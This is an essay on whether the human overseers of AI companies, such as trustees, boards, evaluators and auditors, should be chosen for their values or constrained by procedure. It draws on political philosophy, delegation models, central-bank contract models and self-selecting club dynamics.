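# Choosing the overseers of powerful AI for their values, or binding them by procedure

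## Two ways to make an overseer trustworthy

Directors, trustees, outside evaluators, auditors and public officials oversee the companies that build powerful AI systems, and their job is to stop those companies if necessary. Oversight depends on these people acting well even when they stand to lose by it. One approach is to choose people who already care about the purpose, such as safety or the public good. Another is to bind whoever holds the post with rules on terms of office, disclosure, review and removal. Most oversight bodies do some of each, so the dispute is about which method to rely on more, and for which tasks.

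A company's board may have to decide whether to hold back a model that would earn a great deal of money but that its own staff doubt they can control. Two leading developers were close to this position in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

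At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a Safety and Security Committee can intervene, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It may halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, under the terms in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). At Anthropic, a trust of five people with no financial stake appoints most of the directors. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that picking the five is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also could not recall any explicit mandate that a release decision go to Anthropic's board, and choosing good directors does little to make releases safer if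 the board isn't consulted on them.

### What a screen for values looks for

An overseer is a person with formal power to review, block or correct those who build or run powerful AI, or to choose the people who do. Value screening means choosing overseers by evidence of their commitment to a purpose. A procedural check is a rule that constrains overseers whatever their values, such as a fixed term, a power of removal, outside review, disclosure, audit, or a division of powers.

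Value screening is meant to select committed overseers, people who would pursue the body's stated purpose even if nobody were watching and it required some personal sacrifice. This commitment matters most when overseers are unobserved, so screeners have to infer it from signs such as a candidate's past jobs, sacrifices and public statements. Some candidates will be false positives, who show these signs without holding the values.

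Companies often screen overseers for something other than values. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained why the company was giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It asked evaluators for expertise, including a grasp of how tests of a model can go wrong, and for independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. Neither is evidence of values, because an expert may not care much whether a dangerous model is released, and a person without equity may still want to please those who hold it. The ban on equity is a procedural check applied when evaluators are chosen, since it binds candidates whatever their values and an outsider can verify it.

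These categories overlap in actual appointments. Anthropic now describes its trustees as chosen for their expertise and independent of management and investors, but when its board picked the first trustees, it also looked for strong character. In September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director. His career is evidence of both knowledge and concern, and it is unclear how much each counted in his appointment.

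It is hard to tell whether an overseer is committed to a mission or loyal to the person who founded it. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which in Frazier's view could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. A founder looking for commitment to the mission may well choose the same old colleagues and long-standing allies as one looking for personal loyalty. The difference shows only when the founder's wishes conflict with the mission, years after the appointments were made.

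### Plato, Hume and Madison

Plato's *Republic* makes the fullest early case for screening. In it, Socrates asks how a city should find rulers who will hold to the belief that they must do what is best for it. He argues that people can be persuaded out of this belief or forget it, and that pain, pleasure or fear can also make them give it up. The city therefore sets children tasks in which they might forget the belief or be deceived, puts them through toil and pain, and exposes them to terrors and pleasures. Those who pass these tests as boys, youths and men become guardians, and the city rejects the rest.

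This is a far more demanding screen than any company could run on a candidate for its board, and Plato still did not trust it alone. When Glaucon, the other speaker, says that the guardians have surely had a good education, Socrates will not confirm it and turns to rules. Guardians may own only necessities, must keep their houses and storerooms open to others, and receive a stipend that covers their needs with nothing left over. In modern terms, these are a ban on financial interests, a duty of disclosure and a fixed salary. Socrates argues that even well-chosen guardians will turn from helpers of the citizens into their masters if they acquire land and money.

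The modern objection to guardianship goes further. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises the political theorist Robert Dahl as arguing that the demands on guardians' knowledge and virtue are practically impossible to meet, and that no identifiable group has shown the competence required. This is a strong argument against handing a whole state to a vetted class, but a weaker one against giving a committee one narrow power, such as delaying a product.

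In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume endorsed a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave, though he found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" and "false in fact". He gave two reasons. Honour restrains individuals, but it restrains them much less in a group, because members can count on their own party's approval for whatever serves the party. And assemblies decide by majority, so if most members follow their self-interest, the whole assembly acts as though it had no honest member.

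Majority voting makes a board more reliable than its individual members if each is more likely than not to be committed, and less reliable if each is more likely not to be. If each member of a five-member board independently has a 70 per cent chance of being committed, the chance of a committed majority is about 84 per cent. If the screen is poor and each member's chance is only 40 per cent, the figure drops to about 32 per cent. Hume asserted without argument that self-interest will always sway the majority, and much of the case against screening depends on whether he was right. The calculation also assumes that mistakes about different members are unrelated. If one founder picks all five by the same misleading sign, the mistakes will tend to occur together, and the advantage of having several members is lost.

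Hume's own example is less purely procedural than the maxim. Hume thought the House of Commons had enough power to dominate the rest of the British constitution, but didn't do so because the Crown had many offices to give away and with these, "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", could command a majority. The design therefore needed both patronage and some honest members. Patronage would be an awkward tool to copy for AI oversight, because favours from the company under review would be a route to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees or another interested party.

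James Madison asked for both methods in two 1788 essays defending the draft American constitution. (The essays appeared under a pen name, and some editions leave open whether Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote them.) The famous one, *The Federalist 51*, is about checks. It remarks that a government of angels would need no controls, and proposes to make up for "the defect of better motives" by setting officeholders' ambitions against one another. Under its plan, each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. It makes an exception for judges, because the post needs unusual qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

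In *Federalist No. 57*, the less quoted essay, Hamilton and Madison put selection first. They argue that every constitution should aim to obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. They consider a limited term the best precaution. Gratitude and pride also tie representatives to the voters, but the essay judges these ties very insufficient without frequent elections. The parallel with AI weakens here because the scheme depends on a public that can decline to re-elect its representatives, and the trustees of an AI company face no electorate.

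Madison's warning about absolute vetoes applies better to AI oversight. He wrote that such a veto might not be used firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might be abused on extraordinary ones. A power to halt a model's release is a veto of this sort. A rule can create that power, but it does not give overseers the nerve to use it against a chief executive in ordinary circumstances.

### Where each method can act

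If a sound design needs both choosing overseers for their values and binding them by procedure, its designers must decide where to use each. Either can be used at any stage, from nomination and appointment through tenure, decisions and the review of decisions to removal and succession.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023) lists five choices a company faces when setting up such a body: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process (including whether decisions bind the company), and resources. Most of the detail is procedural, including quorums and notice periods. On membership, the paper advises companies to consider at least expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception, a list that does not include commitment to reducing risk.

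For each stage, the table pairs an example of value screening with a procedural check. Examples without a named person or body are invented. Meta's Oversight Board, which appears several times, rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram.

| Stage | Value screening | Procedural check |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Plato's candidates face trials of pain, fear and pleasure | The public may suggest members for Meta's Oversight Board |
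| Appointment | Anthropic's board looks for strong character in the first trustees | A formation committee appoints the first members of Meta's Oversight Board |
| Tenure | Colleagues renew a member who has shown commitment | Terms at Meta's Oversight Board last three years, with two renewals at most |
| Decision | Members follow their own judgement of what the purpose requires | OpenAI's directors may weigh only the mission on safety and security issues |
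| Review | Members ask one another whether a decision served the purpose | METR publishes its own assessments of risk at Anthropic |
| Removal | Members expel a colleague who has lost faith in the purpose | Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the charter |
| Succession | Plato's guardians demote any of their own sons unfit to rule | Voters choose again at Madison's frequent elections |

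Screening looks most natural at the top of the table and most dangerous near the bottom. A body that expels members for lacking the right values will struggle to tell lost commitment from honest disagreement. The usual safeguard is removal for cause, which allows dismissal only on stated grounds such as misconduct, never for disagreement. Schuett and colleagues likewise argue that no one should be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions. However, this means that a member who passed screening without having the right values, but who breaks no rule, stays until the term ends.

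Authorities disagree more sharply about who should choose a board's future members. Schuett and colleagues thought a board would be more independent if it chose them itself, since otherwise the company could steer it over time. Anthropic's trustees work in roughly this way, selecting new trustees in consultation with the company. A body whose members choose their successors is called self-perpetuating. Madison thought any self-appointed authority "a precarious security", because a power independent of society may take up unjust views as easily as just ones. Letting the company appoint members invites capture, while self-appointment invites entrenchment, the use of a body's powers to make its members or their views hard to replace. Self-appointment also does not rule out value drift, in which the body's working values move away from its founding purpose as members change or change their minds.

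Committed overseers also achieve little without formal powers. The police-technology company Axon had an ethics board of eleven, and in 2022 it announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine members resigned publicly, which is decent evidence that they held the values they were chosen for, but the board then effectively ceased to operate. If Axon had been required to consult the board and abide by its vote, the same members could have voted on the plan instead of resigning.

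### The overseers at issue in 2026

Company trusts and boards, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, hold legal powers over a company's directors or managers. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who have nearly the same access as employees and report on the risks they find. Auditors check a company's conduct against a standard or a promise. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Regulators and other public authorities draw their powers from law. Delaware's attorney general used such powers to secure safety commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object to its restructuring.

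Oversight posts differ widely in how much they leave to the holder's judgement. An auditor who checks whether a company ran a promised test has a standard to apply, and a second auditor can repeat the work. A trustee choosing directors for the next decade has little to go on except a view of the purpose they serve. One mix of screening and rules is unlikely to suit both.

### How strong the evidence is

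Formal models can show that a conclusion follows from assumptions about motives and information. They are good at exposing a hidden premise, such as the independence of errors in the five-member board above, but they cannot show how common committed people are. Studies of character tests address that gap by comparing what a test predicted with what people later did. These studies are limited by their low stakes, since a test that predicts petty theft at work may be a poor predictor of how someone would cast a vote worth billions.

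Field experiments give the firmest evidence of cause and effect, because researchers assign a recruitment message or an audit at random, but the settings are usually very different from a boardroom. Statistics on judges, central bankers and other officeholders cover people whose seniority and discretion are closer to those of an AI overseer. However, nobody assigns such people at random, and a government that picks officials for their views may differ from others in many ways. Only histories of bodies that vet members for their values follow screening through several generations of successors. There are few such cases, and each has many possible explanations for how it turned out.

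The record of AI oversight bodies comes from the right setting but is otherwise weak evidence. It is short, it covers a handful of organisations, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The right to disclose that evidence was redacted is a useful procedural check, because readers at least know what kind of gap the report has.

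OpenAI's committee presents the same difficulty. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model and had met no pushback. This is evidence that the committee can delay models in practice. But the coalition could not find out when or why it had done so, and without the reasons, the two delays don't show whether its members would have risked their seats or were working through a checklist.

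## Models of choosing an agent and of constraining one

Economists and political scientists use models of delegation to study the problem of relying on someone whose motives are hard to see. A principal, such as a voter, a legislature or a company's founders, hands a decision to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. The principal may pick the wrong person because it sees only part of what the agent values, a problem economists call adverse selection. Even a promising appointee may shirk or sell out when the principal can't fully observe what they do, which economists call moral hazard. Screening for values addresses adverse selection, while most procedural checks address moral hazard.

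AI oversight involves a chain of principal-agent relationships. Anthropic's trustees choose directors, the directors supervise managers, and the managers direct the staff who test AI models. Most formal models cover only one link in such a chain, so they leave out how a failure at one link can undermine good choices at the next.

### Selecting good types or punishing bad conduct

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the Stanford political scientist Fearon defines an agent as accountable to someone if the agent is obliged to act on that person's behalf and that person can reward or punish the agent for how they do it. Fearon asks whether voters use elections to punish poor performance or to choose good people for the next term, since these aims can conflict.

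If all politicians are alike, voters lose nothing by dismissing an incumbent. They can therefore credibly threaten to do so whenever results fall below a standard, and they can set that standard at the level that draws the most effort. Now suppose that some politicians are better than others. After a mediocre term, voters might think the incumbent 60 per cent likely to be a good type, against 50 per cent for an untried challenger. Voters who care about the future will then keep the incumbent, even if the old standard called for dismissal. Politicians can foresee this, so the threat of dismissal motivates them less.

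The seriousness of the conflict depends on what makes someone a good type. If a good type is a person who resists temptation, misconduct reveals a bad type, and dismissal both punishes the misconduct and removes the bad type. The conflict is sharper for other qualities, such as technical knowledge. A board that depends on one member's rare expertise may keep that member after a lapse, because the likely replacement would be honest but unable to follow the evidence. This is a realistic worry because AI companies draw on a small pool of specialists.

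In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), the Harvard political theorist Jane Mansbridge described a model in which the principal puts more effort into finding an agent who already wants the right things and relatively little into monitoring. This is efficient when the agent faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and must act flexibly. The agent must still account to the principal, but more through explanation and discussion than through reward and punishment. In the journal version of the paper, Mansbridge stressed that real relationships always mix selection with sanctions.

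A trustee who appoints directors for an AI company fits all three of those conditions. But Mansbridge also requires candidates to have a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. This is harder to satisfy because people earn such a reputation through behaviour that others can see, and the selection model is most useful where behaviour is hard to see. A candidate's earlier career can help only if it included similar decisions that others could see.

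Sanctions can also do harm when the principal is badly informed. Gersen and Stephenson, in *Over-Accountability*, describe cases in which a fully rational but imperfectly informed principal rewards bad actions and punishes good ones, so that more accountability makes the agent less likely to serve the principal. AI oversight is prone to this. If a committee blocks a model that would have caused a disaster, the public sees only a delayed product, just as it would if the model had been harmless. Members who want to keep their seats therefore have a reason to approve both kinds of model.

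In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole argue that the power to vote officials out lets the public screen and discipline them, but also tempts officials to pander. The case for "judges", officials whom voters cannot remove, is strongest when the public knows little about the right decision and takes a long time to learn how it turned out. Both conditions hold for many judgements about AI risk. This supports giving overseers long, secure terms, though such terms make the initial choice of overseer matter more.

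### Central banks as a worked case

Central banking is an especially useful case because economists have modelled both choosing an agent and constraining one as remedies for the same problem, and can compare them in the same units. A central banker promises low inflation, but once people have planned around the promise, the banker is tempted to break it because a little unexpected inflation would raise output for a while.

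Suppose that society's loss in a given year is

loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

and that output follows

y = π − πᵉ + ε.

Here π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they fixed wages. Output differs from its normal level by y, and society would like it to differ by k, which is above zero if, for example, taxes hold normal output too low. Society puts weight λ on output relative to inflation, and ε is a random shock to output that averages zero, such as a good or bad harvest. Squaring the terms gives large misses disproportionate weight.

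Workers and firms fix wages first. The shock then hits, and the banker sees it before setting inflation. Taking expectations as given, a banker who wants to minimise society's loss chooses

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ).

Workers and firms can work this out too. They do not know the shock in advance, so they expect the average of this expression, and the only expectation that proves right on average is πᵉ = λk. Putting this back into the equations gives

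π = λk − λε / (1 + λ) and y = ε / (1 + λ).

Average inflation is therefore too high by λk, an excess economists call the inflation bias. Society doesn't benefit from the extra inflation, because output still averages its normal level.

This banker wants exactly what society wants. The bias still arises because nothing commits them to ignore the temptation later, so even a perfect screen for people who share society's aims would not reduce it.

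With λ = 1, k = 2 and a shock variance of 1, inflation averages 2. That inflation adds 4 to the expected loss, the lasting gap between actual and desired output adds another 4, and the shocks add 0.5, for a total of 8.5.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a remedy by selection: appoint a banker who cares less about output than society does. If the banker's weight on output, λ, is 0.5, inflation averages 1, and the expected loss, judged by society's λ of 1, falls to about 5.56. But this banker offsets only a third of each shock to output, while one with society's preferences would offset half.

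*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995) instead proposes a contract that ties the banker's rewards to inflation. Suppose the contract imposes a penalty of c for each unit of inflation. Average inflation then becomes λk − c/2, so a penalty of c = 2λk, or 4 in this example, brings it to zero. The penalty per unit is the same whatever the shock, so it does not distort the banker's response to shocks. The expected loss is 4.5, and no rule for setting inflation could achieve a lower one in this model.

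| Arrangement | Average inflation | Share of each shock offset | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy (λ = 1) | 2 | One half | 8.5 |
| Appointee with λ = 0.5 | 1 | One third | 5.56 |
| Best possible appointee (λ ≈ 0.14) | 0.29 | One eighth | 4.86 |
| Appointee who ignores output (λ = 0) | 0 | None | 5.0 |
| Penalty of 4 per unit of inflation | 0 | One half | 4.5 |

Rogoff concluded that the ideal appointee places "a large, but finite, weight on inflation". Consistent with this, an appointee with a λ of about 0.14 does better than one who ignores output completely. Ignoring output also does more harm as the shocks get larger, and once their variance passes 8, appointing a banker who does so is worse than having no remedy at all. In AI oversight, the counterpart would be a trustee who gives no weight to a model's benefits. Such a trustee would resist commercial pressure but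 would handle badly any emergency in which holding the model back did more harm than releasing it.

Rogoff's remedy also assumes that everyone can see what kind of banker society has appointed. Suppose instead that half of those who pass the screen have a λ of 0.5 and the other half are false positives with a λ of 1. If workers and firms cannot tell them apart, they expect inflation of about 1.43. The expected loss averages about 6.7 across the two types. It is about 7.1 under the genuine appointee, because this banker delivers less inflation than people expected and output suffers. It is only about 6.4 under the false positive, so someone judging the two bankers by a single term's results would prefer the false positive.

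A penalty works better under this uncertainty. If the government sets it so that inflation averages zero across the two types, the expected loss is about 4.7. A Bank of England paper, *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, compared Walsh's linear penalty with an explicit inflation target for a banker whose preferences are uncertain. Both could remove the bias, but society did better under the penalty because the uncertainty caused much less variation in inflation.

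Selection and constraint can also complement each other. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, studied a case in which an inflation target removed all of the bias but left inflation too variable. Giving the target to a banker of Rogoff's type corrected the excess variability. Svensson also thought targets were much easier to implement than contracts.

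### What a penalty needs

The penalty does best in the table only if someone can measure the outcome and someone will enforce the penalty. Inflation is fairly easy to measure, and a government can base the penalty on the published figure without knowing what the banker knew about the economy. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, judged that New Zealand's system most resembled a performance contract, though events had not yet really tested it. The simple penalty also depends on the banker sharing society's preferences. Walsh noted that the best contract is more complicated if the banker does not. So even this procedural remedy relies to some extent on knowing the appointee's values.

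Bennett McCallum, an American economist, objected that someone must want to enforce the contract. A government that wants a burst of output before an election won't want to punish a central banker for providing it. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that any commitment problem applies to the central bank and the government together, so a contract between them only moves the temptation from the bank to the government.

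The objection is even stronger when an AI company writes the penalties for its own overseers or managers. If the company's leaders want to release a model, they will be reluctant to punish a director for approving it. Enforcement would have to come from someone who does not share in the gains, such as a court or a public authority with power over the company. Even a public authority may face pressure to let a national industry move faster.

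In *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum also denied that the bias was inevitable, arguing that a central bank can respond flexibly to shocks without inflating on average. In the worked example, a banker with society's own λ could decide to offset half of each shock and otherwise keep inflation at zero, which would bring the loss to 4.5 without a contract. Rogoff looked for a banker with unusual preferences, whereas McCallum's has ordinary preferences but keeps a promise even when breaking it looks attractive. McCallum's banker is closer to a committed overseer, whom a search for people with strong views on safety might miss.

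The temptation in these models also arises in AI oversight. A company can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous AI system, then find the promise costly to keep once the system exists. The temptation may be stronger than a central banker's, because workers and firms foresee inflation and cancel out its benefits on average, while a company that breaks its promise can profit. Like central bankers, overseers also have private information.

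The comparison fails on measurable outcomes, because no statistical office publishes a figure for the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe. The worst harms may be rare and arrive long after the decision, and people will disagree about their causes. A penalty charged after a catastrophe might come too late to matter and could not match the harm. Companies can count smaller things, such as reported incidents or failed safety tests, but a penalty on reported incidents may just discourage reporting.

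Penalties work better for promises an auditor can check, such as running a test before release, provided an independent body imposes them. They don't suit the question of whether it was the right test, at least until someone finds a measure of risk that experts trust and companies cannot easily manipulate.

When outcomes are hard to write into a contract, a principal can limit the agent's choices directly. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a monetary authority with private information about the economy. Freedom to use that information is valuable, but it also lets the authority give in to the temptation to inflate. Their solution was to cap inflation and allow discretion below the cap, which should be tighter when the temptation is stronger or the private information matters less. An AI company could similarly ban the release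 of models above a stated danger level and leave lesser cases to its overseers. However, inflation is a published number, while the overseers would still have to judge whether a model exceeded the danger level.

The chapter *Institutions for Monetary Stability* observed that earlier models, including Rogoff's and Walsh's, all treated inflation bias as the central problem, and it paid more attention to expertise. It proposed that politicians choose a board of trustees for the central bank, and that the trustees choose the policymakers, who would be free to set both goals and methods. This was meant to bring advances in economic understanding into policy quickly. Anthropic's trust has a similar two-tier structure. Having two tiers could shield decisions from short-term pressure, but it adds another set of people whose values outsiders have to judge.

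### When to choose an ally

Many models of delegation support the ally principle, which is that a principal should delegate to the available agent whose aims are closest to their own. Suppose a policy's result depends on a shock with a variance of 1 that only the agent can see, and the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the result and their ideal. A principal who decides alone has an expected loss of 1. An agent who is free to choose the policy will cancel out the shock and produce their own ideal result. If that result is 0.5 away from the principal's ideal, the principal's loss is 0.25, and if the agent's aims are identical to the principal's, the loss is zero.

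The principle can fail when agents differ in knowledge. An ally who knows nothing about the shock leaves the principal with a loss of 1, while an expert whose ideal is 0.5 away, and whose remaining error has a variance of 0.1, leaves a loss of 0.35. This is an argument against an AI company picking a sympathetic trustee who cannot follow a technical dispute, unless good advisers can supply the knowledge the trustee lacks.

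The ally principle also fails in the central bank example. An ally with society's λ produced a loss of 8.5, and bankers with different preferences did better, because the principal's problem was commitment. The ally principle assumes that the principal wants the agent to do whatever the principal would do at the time. A company founder who expects to be tempted by a profitable release should want overseers who are more cautious than the founder will be when the time comes.

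Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined how far results of this kind depend on the usual assumptions. Surprisingly few needed the principal to dislike risk, but many depended on the technical assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent chooses. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because releasing a much stronger model usually leaves the overseer more uncertain than keeping the old one in service.

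According to *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, the ally principle can also break down simply because principals delegate to institutions whose members have differing preferences. If staff pull decisions in one direction, a head who pulls in the other may bring the result closer to what the principal wants than an exact ally would. A company whose managers are eager to release products might therefore need a board more cautious than the public.

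In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found that the principle could also fail for small differences in bias when the agent could face only a limited number of situations. In some cases the principal even preferred an amateur. A large difference in values still harms the principal in most of these models, but searching for the closest possible match can be wasted effort.

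### Slackers and zealots

In the models so far, the agent has expertise without having to work for it. In practice, overseers have to spend years learning how a particular organisation works, and they may not bother unless they care about the result. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this problem in the American civil service.

"Slackers and Zealots" assumes that some bureaucrats, the zealots, care about policy, while others, the slackers, care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell which is which. A bureaucrat can invest in becoming an expert, and the expertise is worth more in government than elsewhere. Government jobs later pay less than outside jobs, and the legislature can neither pay a bonus for expertise nor punish bad policy outcomes. It can only decide how much freedom to give the bureaucrat in setting policy.

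Slackers see no point in becoming experts and leave for better pay after the first period. Zealots may become experts and stay if the legislature then gives them enough freedom to shape policy. This discretion is a reward that only zealots value. Secure tenure strengthens their incentive to become experts because it gives them longer to use what they have learned.

In return for this expertise, the legislature accepts policies closer to the zealots' views than to its own. Suppose that if it allowed an expert zealot no freedom, unpredictable events would move results an average of 1 unit from the legislature's ideal, and that with complete freedom the zealot would always deliver a result 0.4 units away. The legislature would then be better off granting complete freedom. If the zealot's ideal were 1.5 units away, no freedom would be better than complete freedom, though a narrow range of discretion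 might still be worthwhile.

Gailmard and Patty found only two stable patterns. In one, clerks carry out fixed instructions, acquire no expertise and soon leave. In the other, zealots become experts and stay. The old ideal of a neutral expert, who knows everything relevant and wants only what the legislature wants, is not stable under the model's assumptions. It becomes possible if zealots and the legislature agree completely on policy, but Gailmard and Patty consider that exceptional.

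Having more zealots can also weaken each one's incentive to learn and stay, because a zealot who expects to be replaced by another can take a better-paid job and still get policy made by an expert. So a mission-driven organisation cannot assume that all its members will do the tedious work of oversight, since some may leave it to colleagues who share their values.

AI oversight meets several of these assumptions. Much of the work is hard to assess from outside, and an overseer needs detailed knowledge of a company's systems and people. If the job consists only of following a checklist, the model predicts that it will attract few people willing to acquire that knowledge. This is probably the strongest formal argument for giving committed overseers some discretion. It also helps explain why removing a board's power over important decisions might drive away its best members.

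The fit is poorer for skills that private employers value. Someone who learns to evaluate advanced AI models can sell much of that knowledge to a developer, so even a slacker has a reason to acquire it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled public agencies that cannot tie pay to performance and whose political superiors cannot promise not to interfere. They found that suitable wages and promotion standards could still encourage motivated staff to invest in expertise and stay, but that the policies needed were quite different depending on whether the expertise had little or a lot of private value. Expertise at an AI regulator would often have a lot, so the regulator might have to compete on pay as well as offer meaningful work.

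### Whether checks drive out virtue

Hume advised designing institutions as though everyone were a knave, but this may do harm by changing who takes the job and how they behave in it. The philosopher Philip Pettit took up the problem in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), distinguishing screens from sanctions. Screens determine who gets an opportunity or which options are open to them. Sanctions make some options more or less attractive by rewarding or punishing them.

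Pettit contrasts a strategy centred on deviants with one centred on compliers. A deviant-centred strategy sets sanctions strong enough to control the worst people. But these sanctions apply to everyone, and people who would have behaved well anyway may start to think about what they can get away with. Pettit prefers to begin with screens, then use sanctions that support people's existing reasons for behaving well, with harsher measures in reserve for the occasional knave. For an AI oversight board, this might mean asking members to publish reasons for their decisions before threatening them with fines. Publishing reasons would still expose careless members, while showing conscientious ones that their judgement is worth hearing.

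*Economizing on virtue* (Brennan and Hamlin, 1995) examines the broader claim that institutions that reduce the need for virtue may also weaken it. The paper separates different meanings of "economizing" and "virtue" and presents a simple model of how an institution affects the emergence of virtue. These distinctions matter because a check can reduce the need for virtue without reducing virtue itself. For example, a bank with a locked safe relies less on its clerks' honesty, but the safe doesn't necessarily make them less honest.

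Checks could crowd out commitment by demotivating committed overseers who read constant inspection as distrust, or by deterring such people from applying. They may also deter people who hope to profit corruptly from the post. Bernheim and Kartik (2010) modelled candidates who differ in public spirit and in honesty, meaning how much they would dislike selling out to special interests once in office. In the model, both pay and anti-corruption enforcement affected the quality of government by changing who chose to run. An effective ban on gifts makes a post less attractive to someone who hoped to collect them, but not to an honest candidate.

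The damage from crowding out depends on how well the checks work on everyone else. Suppose that 60 per cent of overseers are committed and make the right decision 90 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 20 per cent of the time. The body is then right 62 per cent of the time. Now suppose that strict checks halve the share of committed members to 30 per cent. The body will be right 76 per cent of the time if the checks also raise the others' rate to 70 per cent, but only 48 per cent of the time if they raise it to 30 per cent.

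These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how often checks put committed people off. But in this example, crowding out seems most harmful where results are hard to verify. Checks improve a knave's conduct most when someone can verify the result, so an auditor's job can lose some committed applicants and still be done better overall. A trustee's choice of directors is harder to verify, so strict checks on it could drive away committed candidates without doing much to restrain the others.

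## Models of how a self-selecting body changes

Overseers eventually retire, resign or die, and someone must pick their successors. In a self-perpetuating body, such as Anthropic's trust, the sitting members choose most new members. Even a founder who chose the first members well must therefore trust their judgement of people the founder may never meet.

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels concluded from studying Europe's socialist parties that even organisations devoted to equality end up under the control of a few leaders. Thousands of members cannot run a party together, so they hand the work to officials. The officials gain skills, contacts and information that ordinary members lack, which helps them stay in office. Michels thought this happened in every complex organisation and called it the iron law of oligarchy.

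*Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes an exception to the iron law of oligarchy, an American printers' union in which two lasting parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. But a board of five is an oligarchy from the start, and it has no mass membership from which an opposition could form. More recent models are a better guide to such a board because they describe how a few members choose who joins them.

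### Voting on future voters

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015, first circulated in 1999) models a club whose members vote on its future size. People join in a fixed order, and later joiners prefer a larger club than earlier ones do. Members know that whoever belongs to the club next year will vote again. Roberts showed that every vote has the outcome preferred by the median member, the one in the middle of the order. He also showed that once the club starts to grow or shrink, it continues in that direction until its size settles.

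A self-selecting body can settle at a size that its median member dislikes. In one of Roberts's examples, with numbers filled in, a club has 13 members and its median member would prefer 12. But in a club of 12, the median member would be someone who wants 10 and would cut the club to that size for good. Suppose the first median member's annual loss is the square of the difference between the club's size and 12. Staying at 13 means a loss of 1 every year, while cutting to 12 means no loss in the first year and a loss of 4 in each later year, when the club has 10 members. If this member gives each year 90 per cent of the weight of the year before, the total loss is 10 from staying and 36 from cutting, so the club stays at 13.

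An AI company's trustees could face the same problem. They might agree that two extra seats for outside experts would improve their decisions, but reject them because a majority that included the experts might then rewrite the charter. Roberts found that resting points of this kind are fragile. If an unexpected event removes the obstacle, the club moves in the direction its median member already wanted.

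Roberts also considered clubs whose members all want fewer colleagues, provided they keep their own places. If exclusion does a member little harm, each successive majority expels the junior half of the club. If it does serious harm, the median member protects junior colleagues for fear of being expelled next. This is a further argument for allowing removal only for cause, because otherwise only the median member's fear of expulsion protects the minority.

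Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin extended this reasoning to constitutions and ruling coalitions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). An arrangement that nobody much likes can last because the better alternatives are unstable. For example, a ruling elite might prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one, but it will keep the absolute monarchy if the middle class would use its new power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least.

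Their earlier paper, *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010), is about incompetent incumbents. In a VoxEU column, they accepted that voters and dictators may struggle to spot talent, but pointed out that this does not explain why people who have proved incompetent stay in office. They blamed incumbents' power to block change.

Suppose Ann and Bob run a committee, and everyone knows Carla would do Bob's job better. Any change needs the consent of at least one sitting member. Bob will refuse, so Ann must decide. But once Carla has a seat, she could consent to replacing Ann with Dev, who is even more capable. Ann foresees this and keeps Bob. If changes needed no incumbent's consent, the public could appoint Carla and Dev at once.

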